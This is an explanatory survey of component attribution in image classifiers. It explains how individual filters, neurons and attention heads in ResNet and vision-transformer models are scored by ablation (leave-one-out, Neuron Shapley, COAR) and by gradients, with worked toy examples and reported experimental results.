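# Locating the neurons, neuron groups and attention heads that drive the decisions of vision models

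## The parts of a vision model that can be scored

An image classifier takes a photograph as an array of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "sports car" or "pelican". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are set by training on example images. Component attribution gives each internal part of the network, or component, a score that estimates how much it contributed to a chosen output, such as the "pelican" score for a particular photograph. People want these scores so they can repair a model that relies on the wrong cue, prune parts that do nothing, or understand how the model works. What counts as a component depends on the architecture, and most of the literature studies convolutional networks or vision transformers.

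### Convolutional networks

The basic part of a convolutional network is the filter, a small grid of weights. The network slides the filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and usually sets negative results to zero. The results, arranged by position, form a feature map, a coarse picture of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Each filter produces one feature map, which researchers often call a channel or a neuron. Filters in each later layer take all the feature maps of the previous layer as input, so they can respond to patterns made of earlier patterns.

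The standard test subject is ResNet-50, one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced. It takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time and so give 64 maps of 112 by 112. Sixteen blocks of three convolutional layers follow. Each block has a shortcut that carries its input around the block and adds it to the result, so that the block computes

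$$\mathbf{y} = \mathcal{F}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{x},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ stands for the three layers. The maps get smaller and more numerous on the way up, and the last block gives 2,048 maps of only 7 by 7. The network then averages each map down to a single number, and a final layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 weighted sums, one for each class of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which most of these networks train.

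The contribution of a map in the last block to the "pelican" score is easy to calculate because it is the map's average multiplied by one weight. A filter in the tenth layer affects the score only through what later layers do with its map, so no single weight gives its contribution. Attribution methods are meant for estimating the contributions of such filters.

### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which uses no convolutional filters. It cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a language model treats words. ViT-B/16, the base-size model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, divides a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also puts an extra vector,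 the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it goes through the layers. The model computes the class scores from the token's final state.

Each of the 12 layers performs two steps on the whole sequence $\mathbf{z}$:

$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell.$$

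LN is a normalisation that keeps the numbers in a steady range. MSA is the attention step, which moves information between positions. It consists of 12 attention heads that work in parallel. For the class token, a head computes one weight for each position in the sequence, with the weights summing to one, and takes the correspondingly weighted sum of what it reads there. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the attention output at the class token as a plain double sum over heads $h$ and positions $i$,

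$$\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \alpha_i^{h}\, W^{h}\, \mathbf{z}_i,$$

in which $\alpha_i^h$ is the attention weight and $W^h$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. MLP is the feed-forward step. It handles each position separately, expanding the 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, passing these through a non-linear function and compressing the result back to 768. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, take these hidden units as the neurons of a vision transformer.

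The attention and feed-forward steps each add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. The final class token therefore equals its starting value plus everything the 12 attention steps and 12 feed-forward steps have added to it. Setting aside the last normalisation, a component's direct contribution is the amount it adds to this final representation. This excludes its indirect effect through later layers that use its output. Direct contributions can be separated less cleanly in a ResNet, because it applies a non-linear function after each addition.

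Gandelsman and colleagues study CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text descriptions and used often in this literature. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, which is often a vision transformer. To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes a phrase such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each class name and scores each class by the similarity between its encoded phrase and the encoded image. It then picks the class with the highest score.

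### How many parts there are

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) points out that the same model can be divided into parts in several legitimate ways. A transformer's components might be whole attention blocks, single heads or individual weights, and the choice determines how many components there are to score.

| Model | Component | Number |
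|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional filter | 22,720 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention head | 144 |
| ViT-B/16 | feed-forward neuron | 36,864 |
| ViT-B/16 | row of a weight matrix | 82,944 |

The first figure is the number of filters in the 49 convolutional layers of the main path, excluding the small convolutions on a few of the shortcuts. Each of the 12 transformer layers has 12 heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons. Each row of a weight matrix holds the weights that produce one output number. Each transformer layer has four attention matrices with 768 rows each and two feed-forward matrices with 3,072 and 768 rows, for a total of 6,912 rows.

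In their appendix, Shah and colleagues call all 82,944 rows "neurons", but Wang and colleagues use the word for a kind of hidden unit that fewer than half of those rows produce. Two papers can therefore both claim to score the neurons of the same ViT-B/16 but score different sets.

The number of units also limits which experiments are feasible. Switching off each head in turn takes 144 extra runs per image, and trying every pair of heads takes 10,296, which is feasible. ResNet-50 has about 258 million pairs of filters. Studies of heads can therefore be exhaustive where studies of filters have to sample or approximate, but a head is a much coarser unit than a filter.

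### Pixels, training data and components

Component attribution is related to two older methods, feature attribution and data attribution. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) define all three in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Feature attribution scores the parts of the input, which are pixels in the case of a photograph, and usually presents the result as a heat map. Data attribution scores the training examples by how much each one influenced the output. Component attribution scores the parts of the trained model. If a network labels a photograph "sports car", a feature method might mark the roofline, a data method might return forty training photographs of coupés, and a component method might name a filter in the tenth layer. Zhang and colleagues argue that the three fields use much the same techniques (perturbation, gradients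 and linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they apply them to.

A vision model applies the same filters to every image, so it makes sense to measure how much a filter matters for a class or a whole dataset. Averaging a pixel's score over many photographs means little, because the pixel in row 50, column 80 may show a headlight in one photograph and sky in the next.

A score for one image is a local score. The simplest way to get a global one is to average local scores $s_k(x)$ for component $k$ over a set $S$ of images:

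$$\bar{s}_k(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} s_k(x).$$

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls the choice of $S$ the distribution of interest. If $S$ contains a single photograph, the score helps explain why the network classified that photograph as it did. If $S$ contains all the cat photographs, the score helps show what the network relies on for cats in general. If $S$ is the whole dataset, the score picks out parts that matter across nearly all of it.

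However, average scores can mislead. A component that raises the correct class's score by 2 on half of the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half averages to zero, so it appears to have no effect. And a filter that every class depends on will rank high for cats even though it isn't specific to them. To find parts specific to a class, Shah and colleagues address both problems by subtracting a component's mean score on a reference set from its mean on the target images, then dividing by the standard error of the difference. This lowers the rank of components whose scores vary widely from image to image.

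### Switching a part off, and which output to watch

Many scores come from ablation, which means switching a component off. The experimenter overwrites the component's weights or its activation with zero, an average or some other reference value, runs the image through the model again and records how the output changes. Shah and colleagues, who mostly set weights to zero, warn that "Ablation is not removal". The component stays in the network and passes on a value that later layers may never have received in training, so the unfamiliar value itself can cause part of any measured effect.

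The experimenter also has to decide which number to watch. Four choices are common. The class score, or logit, is the raw number the model computes for one class. The probability is what remains after the softmax function, which exponentiates all the class scores and divides each by their total. The loss, for a classifier, is normally the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Shah and colleagues mainly use the correct-class margin,

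$$f(x) = (\text{score of the correct class}) - (\text{highest score of any other class}),$$

which is positive exactly when the model gets the image right.

These can disagree flatly about which part matters. Take a photograph of a sports car, a model with only three classes, and three invented filters A, B and C:

| Switched off | Sports car | Convertible | Minivan | Margin | Probability | Loss |
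|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| A | 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| B | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

A raises all three classes equally, so it has no influence on the decision. It is the only filter that changes the class score, and every other measure gives it zero. B lowers the runner-up, which the class score misses. C lowers a class that was already far behind, so it affects the probability and the loss but not the margin.

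Probability also hardly changes when the model is very sure, even if the scores change a lot. For example, with scores of 12, 4 and 1, cutting the top score to 8 lowers the probability from just under 1 to 0.98. On a single image, loss and probability rank ablations in the same order, since one is a function of the other. Their averages over many images can rank ablations differently, because the loss keeps growing as the probability approaches zero, so a few images with very low probabilities can dominate the mean loss.

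Which output to score depends partly on what one wants to explain. Wang and colleagues use the probability of the correct class. Shah and colleagues switch from the margin to a single class score for a model that classifies chest radiographs, because several labels can be true at once, so there is no single rival class to subtract. Leino and colleagues compare two outputs on VGG16, an older convolutional network, using a photograph of a sports car. When they scored feature maps in one middle layer by their influence on "sports car" alone, the two most influential maps corresponded to a wheel and the side of the car. When they scored the same layer by "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential map covered the hard top. This fits what a person would say distinguishes the two, but the evidence is a handful of pictures judged by eye.

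### Why a single neuron may be the wrong unit

All of this assumes that a neuron or filter is a sensible thing to score. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) gives an old reason to doubt it. A layer has far fewer channels than there are things the network may need to tell apart in a complicated scene, so at least some of those things must correspond to combinations of channels.

They tested this mainly on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, using over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each concept they found the single filter whose active region best overlapped the labelled region. Then they learned a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer to mark out the same region. The combination did better on average, and for colours it beat the best single filter by up to four times. To see how many filters a concept needs,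 they kept only the filters with the largest weights and relearned those weights. Marking out where a concept lies in the image worked best with about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Deciding whether the concept was present took up to 50 filters for most categories, and about 15 for scenes.

Fong and Vedaldi also report the converse, that one filter often helps to encode several unrelated concepts. Both findings make a filter's score harder to interpret. If a filter responds to both dog faces and printed text, a high score on a photograph does not show which of the two mattered. The problem is worse when several filters carry the same feature. Suppose a class score depends on the larger of two filters' outputs, and both respond equally to wheels. Switching off either filter alone changes nothing, so both score zero, even though switching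 off both removes the wheel's contribution to the class score.

Fong and Vedaldi learned their weights from outside the network, so their experiment shows that a combination of filters contains the information, but not that the network's own later layers get it from that combination. The experiment also concerns concepts that people chose and labelled. Researchers since then have not settled on one way to match concepts to filters. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses three as baselines: one filter per concept, a subset of 16 filters, and a weight on every filter in the layer.

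Scoring groups of neurons instead of single neurons would handle the two wheel filters, but it makes the problem of size much worse. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 filters, and there are about $10^{25}$ ways to pick 16 of them. That is too many to score, so a method that works with groups first needs a rule for deciding which neurons belong together.

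## Scoring parts by switching them off

Three procedures score components by switching them off. Leave-one-out switches off one component at a time. Neuron Shapley switches components off one after another, in many random orders. COAR, the method of Shah and colleagues, switches off random subsets and fits a linear regression to the results. The three can give the same component different scores, mainly because they differ in which other components are off. With any of them, the experimenter must first choose what value replaces a switched-off component, and that choice alone can change the scores.

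### What to put in a component's place

These are the usual choices, where $A(x)$ is the component's activation on image $x$:

| Replacement | Value used instead of $A(x)$ |
|---|---|
| zero | 0 |
| mean | the average of $A$ over a set of images |
| resampled | $A(x')$ for another image $x'$, drawn at random |
| noise | $A(x)$ plus random noise, or pure noise with the same mean and spread as $A$ |
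| counterfactual | $A(x^*)$, where $x^*$ is the same input with only the relevant detail changed |
| optimal | the constant that changes the model's output least on average |

The oldest and easiest way to switch off a part is to set its output to zero. In most convolutional layers of a ResNet, zero is an ordinary value, since a filter outputs zero wherever its pattern is absent. Transformer components have no such natural "off" state, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero arbitrary.

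*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, splits a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average, $A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose a filter outputs 10 on the average photograph and 11 on this one, and feeds straight into the class score with a weight of 1. Zeroing it lowers the score by 11, and mean ablation lowers it by 1. The drop of 11 includes the filter's average contribution of 10, so someone explaining a single decision usually wants the drop of 1, which measures only what the filter adds because of this particular image.

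Replacing a component's output with its mean can give a value the component never produces. For example, a filter that outputs 0 on half of all images and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. Resampling always uses a value the component does produce, but that value may come from a photograph of something else, so later layers may receive one filter's response to a pelican's beak along with another's response to a sports car's wheel.

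Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that a replacement can do. Deletion is the loss of what the component had computed about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the later layers treat the input as a different one, or puts them in a state that never came up in training. Only deletion measures what the component was contributing. To keep spoofing as small as possible, they replace the component with the constant

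$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ is a loss that measures how far apart the two are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are constants, and a resampled value is a constant drawn at random, so the expected loss under any of them is an average of losses that constants produce. An average can't be smaller than its smallest member. Zero ablation and the optimal constant delete the same information, so any extra loss under zero ablation must come from spoofing.

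Li and Janson found that the excess was large when they compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences that the model completes with one of two names. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson treated counterfactual ablation, which swaps only the names in the sentence, as the best of the earlier measures. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking under optimal ablation, 0.825 with the ranking under mean ablation and 0.590 with the ranking under zero ablation.

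That is a single task in a language model, and photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in one detail. Optimal ablation works only for a class or a dataset, so it can't explain individual decisions. If the set of images contains only one photograph, the best constant is the component's own activation on that photograph, so every component scores zero. The method also needs a separate optimisation for each component.

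*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) provides similar evidence from vision models. It examines registers, extra tokens that some vision transformers carry alongside the class token and the image patches. In the small version of a model called DINOv3, setting the four registers to zero throughout the network cut ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 62.1% when the registers were replaced with averages over many images, with noise of the same mean and spread, or with registers from other images. Mean replacement is not always harmless, since replacing the class token with its average cut accuracy to 0.1%, just as zeroing it did. The network therefore seems to need something register-like in those positions but to make almost no use of what the registers hold about the particular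 image. The experiment tested only tokens, so the gap between zeroing and replacement may differ for filters or heads.

### Why ablation is not removal

An unusual value in one layer also disturbs the layers after it. An attention head computes its attention weights from all the tokens, so an unusual token changes which tokens the next layer's heads attend to, which changes the tokens again. Parodi and colleagues measured this effect with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the last layer of DINOv3, attention patterns differed from normal by 0.18 after zeroing the registers and by 0.001 after mean replacement. The effect spreads in much the same way in a convolutional network, where every filter in the next layer takes the altered feature map as input.

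Even when ablation needs no replacement value, a high score shows only that the trained network relies on a component, not that the task requires it. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) tested this on a model that labels genetic sequences, in which each block adds its output to a running sum and so can be skipped cleanly. Skipping some blocks of the trained network lowered accuracy by 0.29. Training a network without those blocks from the start lowered it by only 0.018, because the remaining layers could supply most of the same information.

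How much the replacement value matters also depends on the test. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their effect on factual recall, and the same group came first under zero, mean and swapped values. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared two tests of a transformer. Replacing only the parts identified as necessary gave results within seven percentage points of each other under zero, mean and resampled values. When the experimenters kept only those parts and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The larger spread is expected because the second test replaces almost the whole network.

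Some methods overwrite a component's weights instead of its activation. The mean weight is usually close to zero, because positive and negative weights mostly cancel out, so filling in the mean is nearly the same as filling in zeros. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) confirmed this on a small language model, where the two replacements had almost the same effect on a weight matrix. But zeroing a filter's weights does not always zero its feature map. A ResNet follows each convolution with a normalisation step that subtracts a stored average and adds a learned offset, so a filter with zero weights can still pass on the same constant for every image.

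### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is the simplest score. With $f$ for the chosen output, the score of component $k$ is

$$s_k = f(\text{everything on}) - f(\text{only } k \text{ off}).$$

A positive score means the component was raising the output. (Shah and colleagues reverse the subtraction, which flips the sign.) The predicted output with several components switched off is the original output minus the sum of their scores.

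This method takes one run per component plus one for the intact network, or 22,721 runs per image for the filters of ResNet-50. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

Leave-one-out fails on duplicates such as the two wheel filters described earlier, and a toy network puts numbers on the failure. It has three components with outputs $a = 2$, $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, and its score is

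$$f = \max(a, b) + c.$$

With everything on, the score is 3. It stays at 3 when either of the duplicates $a$ and $b$ is switched off alone, and falls to 2 when $c$ is switched off alone, so leave-one-out gives $a$ and $b$ values of 0 and $c$ a value of 1. Switching off both $a$ and $b$ lowers the score from 3 to 1, although their leave-one-out values predict no change.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this problem by running single ablations on a network that is already damaged. It first switches off the components already known to matter, then compares how much each remaining component matters in the damaged network and in the intact one. In the toy network, switching off $b$ causes no drop while $a$ is on and a drop of 2 once $a$ is off, which identifies $b$ as a backup for $a$. In a transformer with known backup heads, the method ranked a true backup above another head about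 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. This result comes from one model and one benchmark, and the method needs a list of the primary components to start with.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, deal with duplicates by measuring each component in many different company. They borrow a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components and $V(S)$ the network's performance when only the components in $S$ are on. The score of component $i$ is

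$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The numerator is the gain from adding $i$ to a partial network $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the partial networks of that size, so the formula averages the gain within each size and then gives every size equal weight.

This formula is appealing because it is the only one that meets four conditions. A component that never changes the performance gets a score of zero. Two components that are interchangeable in every partial network get the same score. If the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each component's score is the sum of its scores under those two measures. The scores add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every component switched off.

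An equivalent way to compute it is to switch the components off one by one, record how much the performance falls at each step, and average each component's falls over all possible orders. In the toy network, switching off $a$ leaves the output unchanged if $b$ is still on and lowers it by 2 if $b$ is already off. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so $a$ gets a score of 1. Its duplicate $b$ also gets 1, and so does $c$, which always lowers the output by 1. The three scores add up to 3, the whole output.

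Calculating this exactly is hopeless for a real network. Inception-v3, the convolutional network that Ghorbani and Zou mostly studied, has 17,216 filters and so $2^{17{,}216}$ partial networks. They reduce the work in three steps:

1. They sample random orders instead of going through all of them, and average the falls they observe.
2. They stop working through an order once accuracy drops below a set threshold, and count the remaining filters' contributions in that order as zero. Switching off about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random already destroys its accuracy, so this skips most of each order.
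3. They stop sampling filters whose rank is already clear. For each filter they keep an upper and a lower bound on its score. If the aim is to find the top 100, a filter needs more samples only while the 100th-largest score lies between its two bounds. This is a bandit algorithm, named after the gambler who has to decide which slot machines are worth another coin.

On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the third step cut the number of samples by a factor of about eleven. The scores hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.988 between those computed with and without this step. The second step saved roughly another factor of ten.

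The remaining computation is still large. The run on Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, although the 3,000 orders of fewer than 1,500 filters that they describe would require at most 4.5 million evaluations, each on a batch of 128 images. The run produces one set of scores for one performance measure, such as overall accuracy, rather than an explanation for each image.

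The main result was that very few filters matter a great deal. Ghorbani and Zou replaced the highest-scoring filters with their mean outputs and measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs that they had not used for scoring:

| Filters switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 74% |
| top 10 | 38% |
| top 20 | 8% |
| top 30 | about chance |
| 20 at random | no change |

By this measure the top 30 filters matter about as much as 1,700 random ones. Replacing each filter's output with its mean instead of zero preserves its usual background level, so the loss of that level can't explain the collapse. Spoofing may still be involved, since the later layers could have never received that combination of 30 averages in training.

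More of the top 100 filters were in early layers than in late ones. The early filters respond to simple things such as vertical stripes or light and dark, and all the later layers depend on their output.

To find filters specific to a class, Ghorbani and Zou changed the performance measure to the share of that class's images the network recognised, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For zebras, carousels, dumbbells and police vans, switching off the top 40 remaining filters sharply reduced recognition of the class but left overall accuracy intact. Switching off filters chosen by weight size, strength of response or leave-one-out did less damage. One of the zebra filters responded to diagonal stripes, and one of the dumbbell filters to people with bare arms. The evidence is thin because they used only 25 photographs per class to score the filters and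 another 25 to test them.

The duplicates problem raises the possibility that critical filters are an accident of training. One test of this used a SqueezeNet trained with dropout, which switches off random filters during training and encourages the network to spread information across them. That network withstood the loss of high-scoring filters better than an ordinary one, but switching off its top 30 filters still destroyed its performance.

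The same scores can guide repairs. A filter with a negative Shapley value lowers performance, so switching it off should help. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on a SqueezeNet that classified faces as male or female. It was 98.0% accurate on CelebA, the celebrity photographs it had trained on, but only 54.7% accurate on black women in PPB, a set of faces balanced by gender and race. They scored the filters on half of the PPB images, switched off the filters with the most negative values and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy on black women rose to 81.9%, average PPB accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on CelebA fell slightly.

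Another repair was aimed at adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but make the network output a class the attacker chose. Here the performance measure was the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images. Switching off the 16 top-scoring filters cut the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and clean accuracy from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou concede that this does not protect against an attacker who knows which filters are off, because they can design a new attack. Attacks built on other networks without this knowledge succeeded 37% less often on average.

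Neuron Shapley did better in all of these experiments than neuron conductance, a score computed from gradients that takes about the same amount of computation. Conductance needed twice as many filters to bring Inception-v3 down to chance. Repairing the face classifier with conductance took 105 filters and raised average accuracy only to 88.7%. Defending against the attacks with it took 20 filters instead of 16 and left accuracy on clean images at 53.2%.

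### COAR

COAR, short for component attribution via regression, dates from 2024 and comes from the same idea of testing components in company. Shah and colleagues start from a prediction problem, though. Their scores should predict what the network will do when any given subset of components is off. For one image $x$, let $s_k$ be 0 if component $k$ is off and 1 if it is on. COAR approximates the output by a weighted sum,

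$$g(s) = b + \sum_k w_k s_k,$$

and takes the weight $w_k$ as the component's score. The procedure is short. Choose a share of the components at random, set their weights to zero, run the image and record the correct-class margin. Repeat this many thousands of times, each time with a new random subset. Then find the intercept $b$ and the weights $w_k$ that minimise the squared difference between predicted and recorded margins.

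| Network | Components | Share off per run | Runs per image | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

The ResNet-18, a shallower relative of ResNet-50, classified CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The other two networks classified ImageNet. The ratio in the last column shows that the regressions for the larger models have few observations for each unknown. A single ablated network can process many images, but each image needs its own forward passes and its own regression.

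A good set of scores should predict the effects of new ablations. To test this, Shah and colleagues drew fresh random subsets, measured the correlation between the predicted and actual margins, and averaged it over test images. On ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters off, the average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best of the four alternatives they tried. The other three used gradients. They did not include Neuron Shapley, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it predicts ablations better than COAR.

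Squaring the correlations shows that COAR's scores account for about 42% of the variation in the margin across ablated versions of ResNet-50, and leave-one-out's for about 12%. Some of the variation that COAR does not explain comes from interactions between components, and some presumably comes from having only 100,000 runs to fit 22,720 weights.

The test also favors COAR, which learned from random subsets of the same kind it had to predict, while leave-one-out has information only about single ablations. COAR also used more than four times as many runs. This difference matters less than it might, because COAR still beat leave-one-out on ResNet-50 with 20,000 runs, a fifth of its original number and slightly fewer than leave-one-out takes.

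COAR's predictions get worse when more filters are switched off than in the examples used to fit its regression. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters off, the same share as in those examples. It fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. The decline is gentle, but these results cover a narrow range and give little evidence about how well the predictions would hold with half of the network off.

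### The same example under all three methods

With only three components, one can run the regression on all eight subsets. The best fit to $\max(a,b) + c$ has an intercept of 0.5 and a weight of 1 for each component. These are the predictions of the three methods for every subset:

| Switched off | True score | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
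| $a$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| $b$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| $c$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| all three | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out predictions are exact unless both duplicates are off, when they are wrong by 2. The Shapley predictions, which add up the scores of the parts still on, are exact when both duplicates are on or both are off, and 1 too low when only one is on. The regression is always wrong, but never by more than 0.5. By Shah and colleagues' measure, the correlation with the true scores is 0.87 for both the regression and the Shapley values, and 0.50 for leave-one-out. No set of three weights could get all eight cases right, because the effect of $a$ depends on whether $b$ is on.

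The regression and the Shapley values agree on the weights here only because there are two duplicates. If three components each output 2 and the score is their maximum, each has a Shapley value of 0.67 but a regression weight of 0.5. The two differ because the regression over all subsets weights every subset equally, whereas the Shapley formula weights every subset size equally.

A more important difference is that COAR, as Shah and colleagues ran it, doesn't sample all subsets evenly. If each run switches off 5% of ResNet-50's filters, a given pair of duplicates is off together in about one run in 400. If the toy network's three components were part of a large network sampled this way, the weights of $a$ and $b$ would be about 0.1 each instead of 1, while $c$ would keep its weight of 1. COAR would then predict a score of about 2.8 with both $a$ and $b$ off, when the true score is 1. So when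 the ablated share is small, COAR treats duplicates much as leave-one-out does, and scores fitted with different shares aren't directly comparable.

Raising the share of components switched off would expose more duplicates, but it also damages the network. Shah and colleagues found that switching off 15% of the components lowered the accuracy of the ResNets considerably, though not that of the vision transformer. For ResNet-50, scores learned with 5% switched off predicted the effects of small ablations better than scores learned with 10% switched off, but predicted the effects of large ones worse.

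They also checked whether the scores depend on zeroing by instead halving the activations of the chosen filters in the CIFAR-10 network. The two sets of scores were similar enough that one set could predict the effects of the other kind of ablation. With halving, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablated shares between 1% and 40%. This is somewhat reassuring, but halving moves an activation in the same direction as zeroing, so the check doesn't show how the scores would compare with those from mean or resampled values.

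### Rows of weights and attention heads

Shah and colleagues scored rows of weights in ViT-B/16, not attention heads. Each layer has four attention matrices. Three of them compute the queries, keys and values that the heads use, and in each of these three, every one of the 12 heads has 64 rows of its own. The fourth matrix combines the heads' results, and each of its 768 rows draws on all 12 heads.

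Scoring a head by adding up the weights of its 192 own rows would mean predicting the effect of an ablation far outside the regression's data. The regression used only random selections of 5% of the rows, and the chance that any of them included all 192 rows of a head is practically zero. COAR could take whole heads as its components, and the regression would be much easier with 144 heads than with 82,944 rows, but the published ImageNet results are for rows.

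### Adding interactions

Zhang and colleagues relate these methods to others that score parts of an input or training examples. Neuron Shapley is the counterpart of SHAP, which computes Shapley values for the parts of an input. COAR is the counterpart of LIME, which hides parts of an input and fits a linear model to the results, and of datamodels, which do the same with training examples. The paper describes the same trade-off across all these methods: changing one thing at a time misses interactions, and Shapley values capture them but take a lot of computation. A Shapley value still combines the interactions into one number per component. We cannot tell from the scores of 1 for $a$ and $b$ whether the two are duplicates or independent parts that each add 1.

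More recent work keeps COAR's approach of learning a simple stand-in for the network from many perturbed runs, and drops the restriction to a plain sum. In the toy network one extra term is enough. With $s_a$, $s_b$ and $s_c$ for the three switches,

$$f = 2s_a + 2s_b - 2s_a s_b + s_c$$

is exact for all eight subsets, and the coefficient of $-2$ on the product says outright that $a$ and $b$ duplicate each other.

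Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, cite COAR as an accurate predictor of ablations but object that methods of its kind assume that the effects of components add up. They fit a small non-linear network to the behaviour of transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions, and use its derivatives to measure pairwise and three-way interactions. The fit captured 99% of the variation in held-out tests for the median jet in one of the two architectures they studied, but only about 85 to 88% in the other at its greatest depth.

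Despite its title, the study perturbed the particles in the input, not the components of the model. No jet had more than 32 particles, so each had at most 496 pairs. A regression with a term for every pair of filters in ResNet-50 would have thousands of times more unknowns than COAR had runs.

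## Scoring parts with gradients and relevance propagation

Leave-one-out and COAR score components by damaging the network and running it again, which takes tens of thousands of runs per image for ResNet-50. Gradient methods leave the network intact. They run the image through it once, then work backward from the output, as in training, to compute how fast the output changes with each internal value. This backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass and covers every component at once.

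### Gradient times activation

Let $A$ be a component's activation and $f(A)$ the model's output as a function of it. If we follow the slope at the actual value of $A$ in a straight line down to zero, we get

$$f(0) \approx f(A) - A\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(A) - f(0) \approx A\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}.$$

The left side of the second formula is the leave-one-out score under zero ablation, and the right side is gradient times activation. For a feature map, the right side is the sum of these products over all positions. Replacing $A$ on the right with $A - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the component's average activation, gives an estimate for mean ablation instead.

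Shah and colleagues tested a version that uses a filter's weights, because COAR switches filters off by zeroing their weights. The two versions are closely related. Suppose a filter with weights $w_i$ computes $z_p = \sum_i w_i x_{ip}$ at position $p$, with no added constant. Then

$$\sum_i w_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \sum_i w_i \sum_p x_{ip}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_p} = \sum_p z_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_p},$$

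which is gradient times activation for the filter's raw output.

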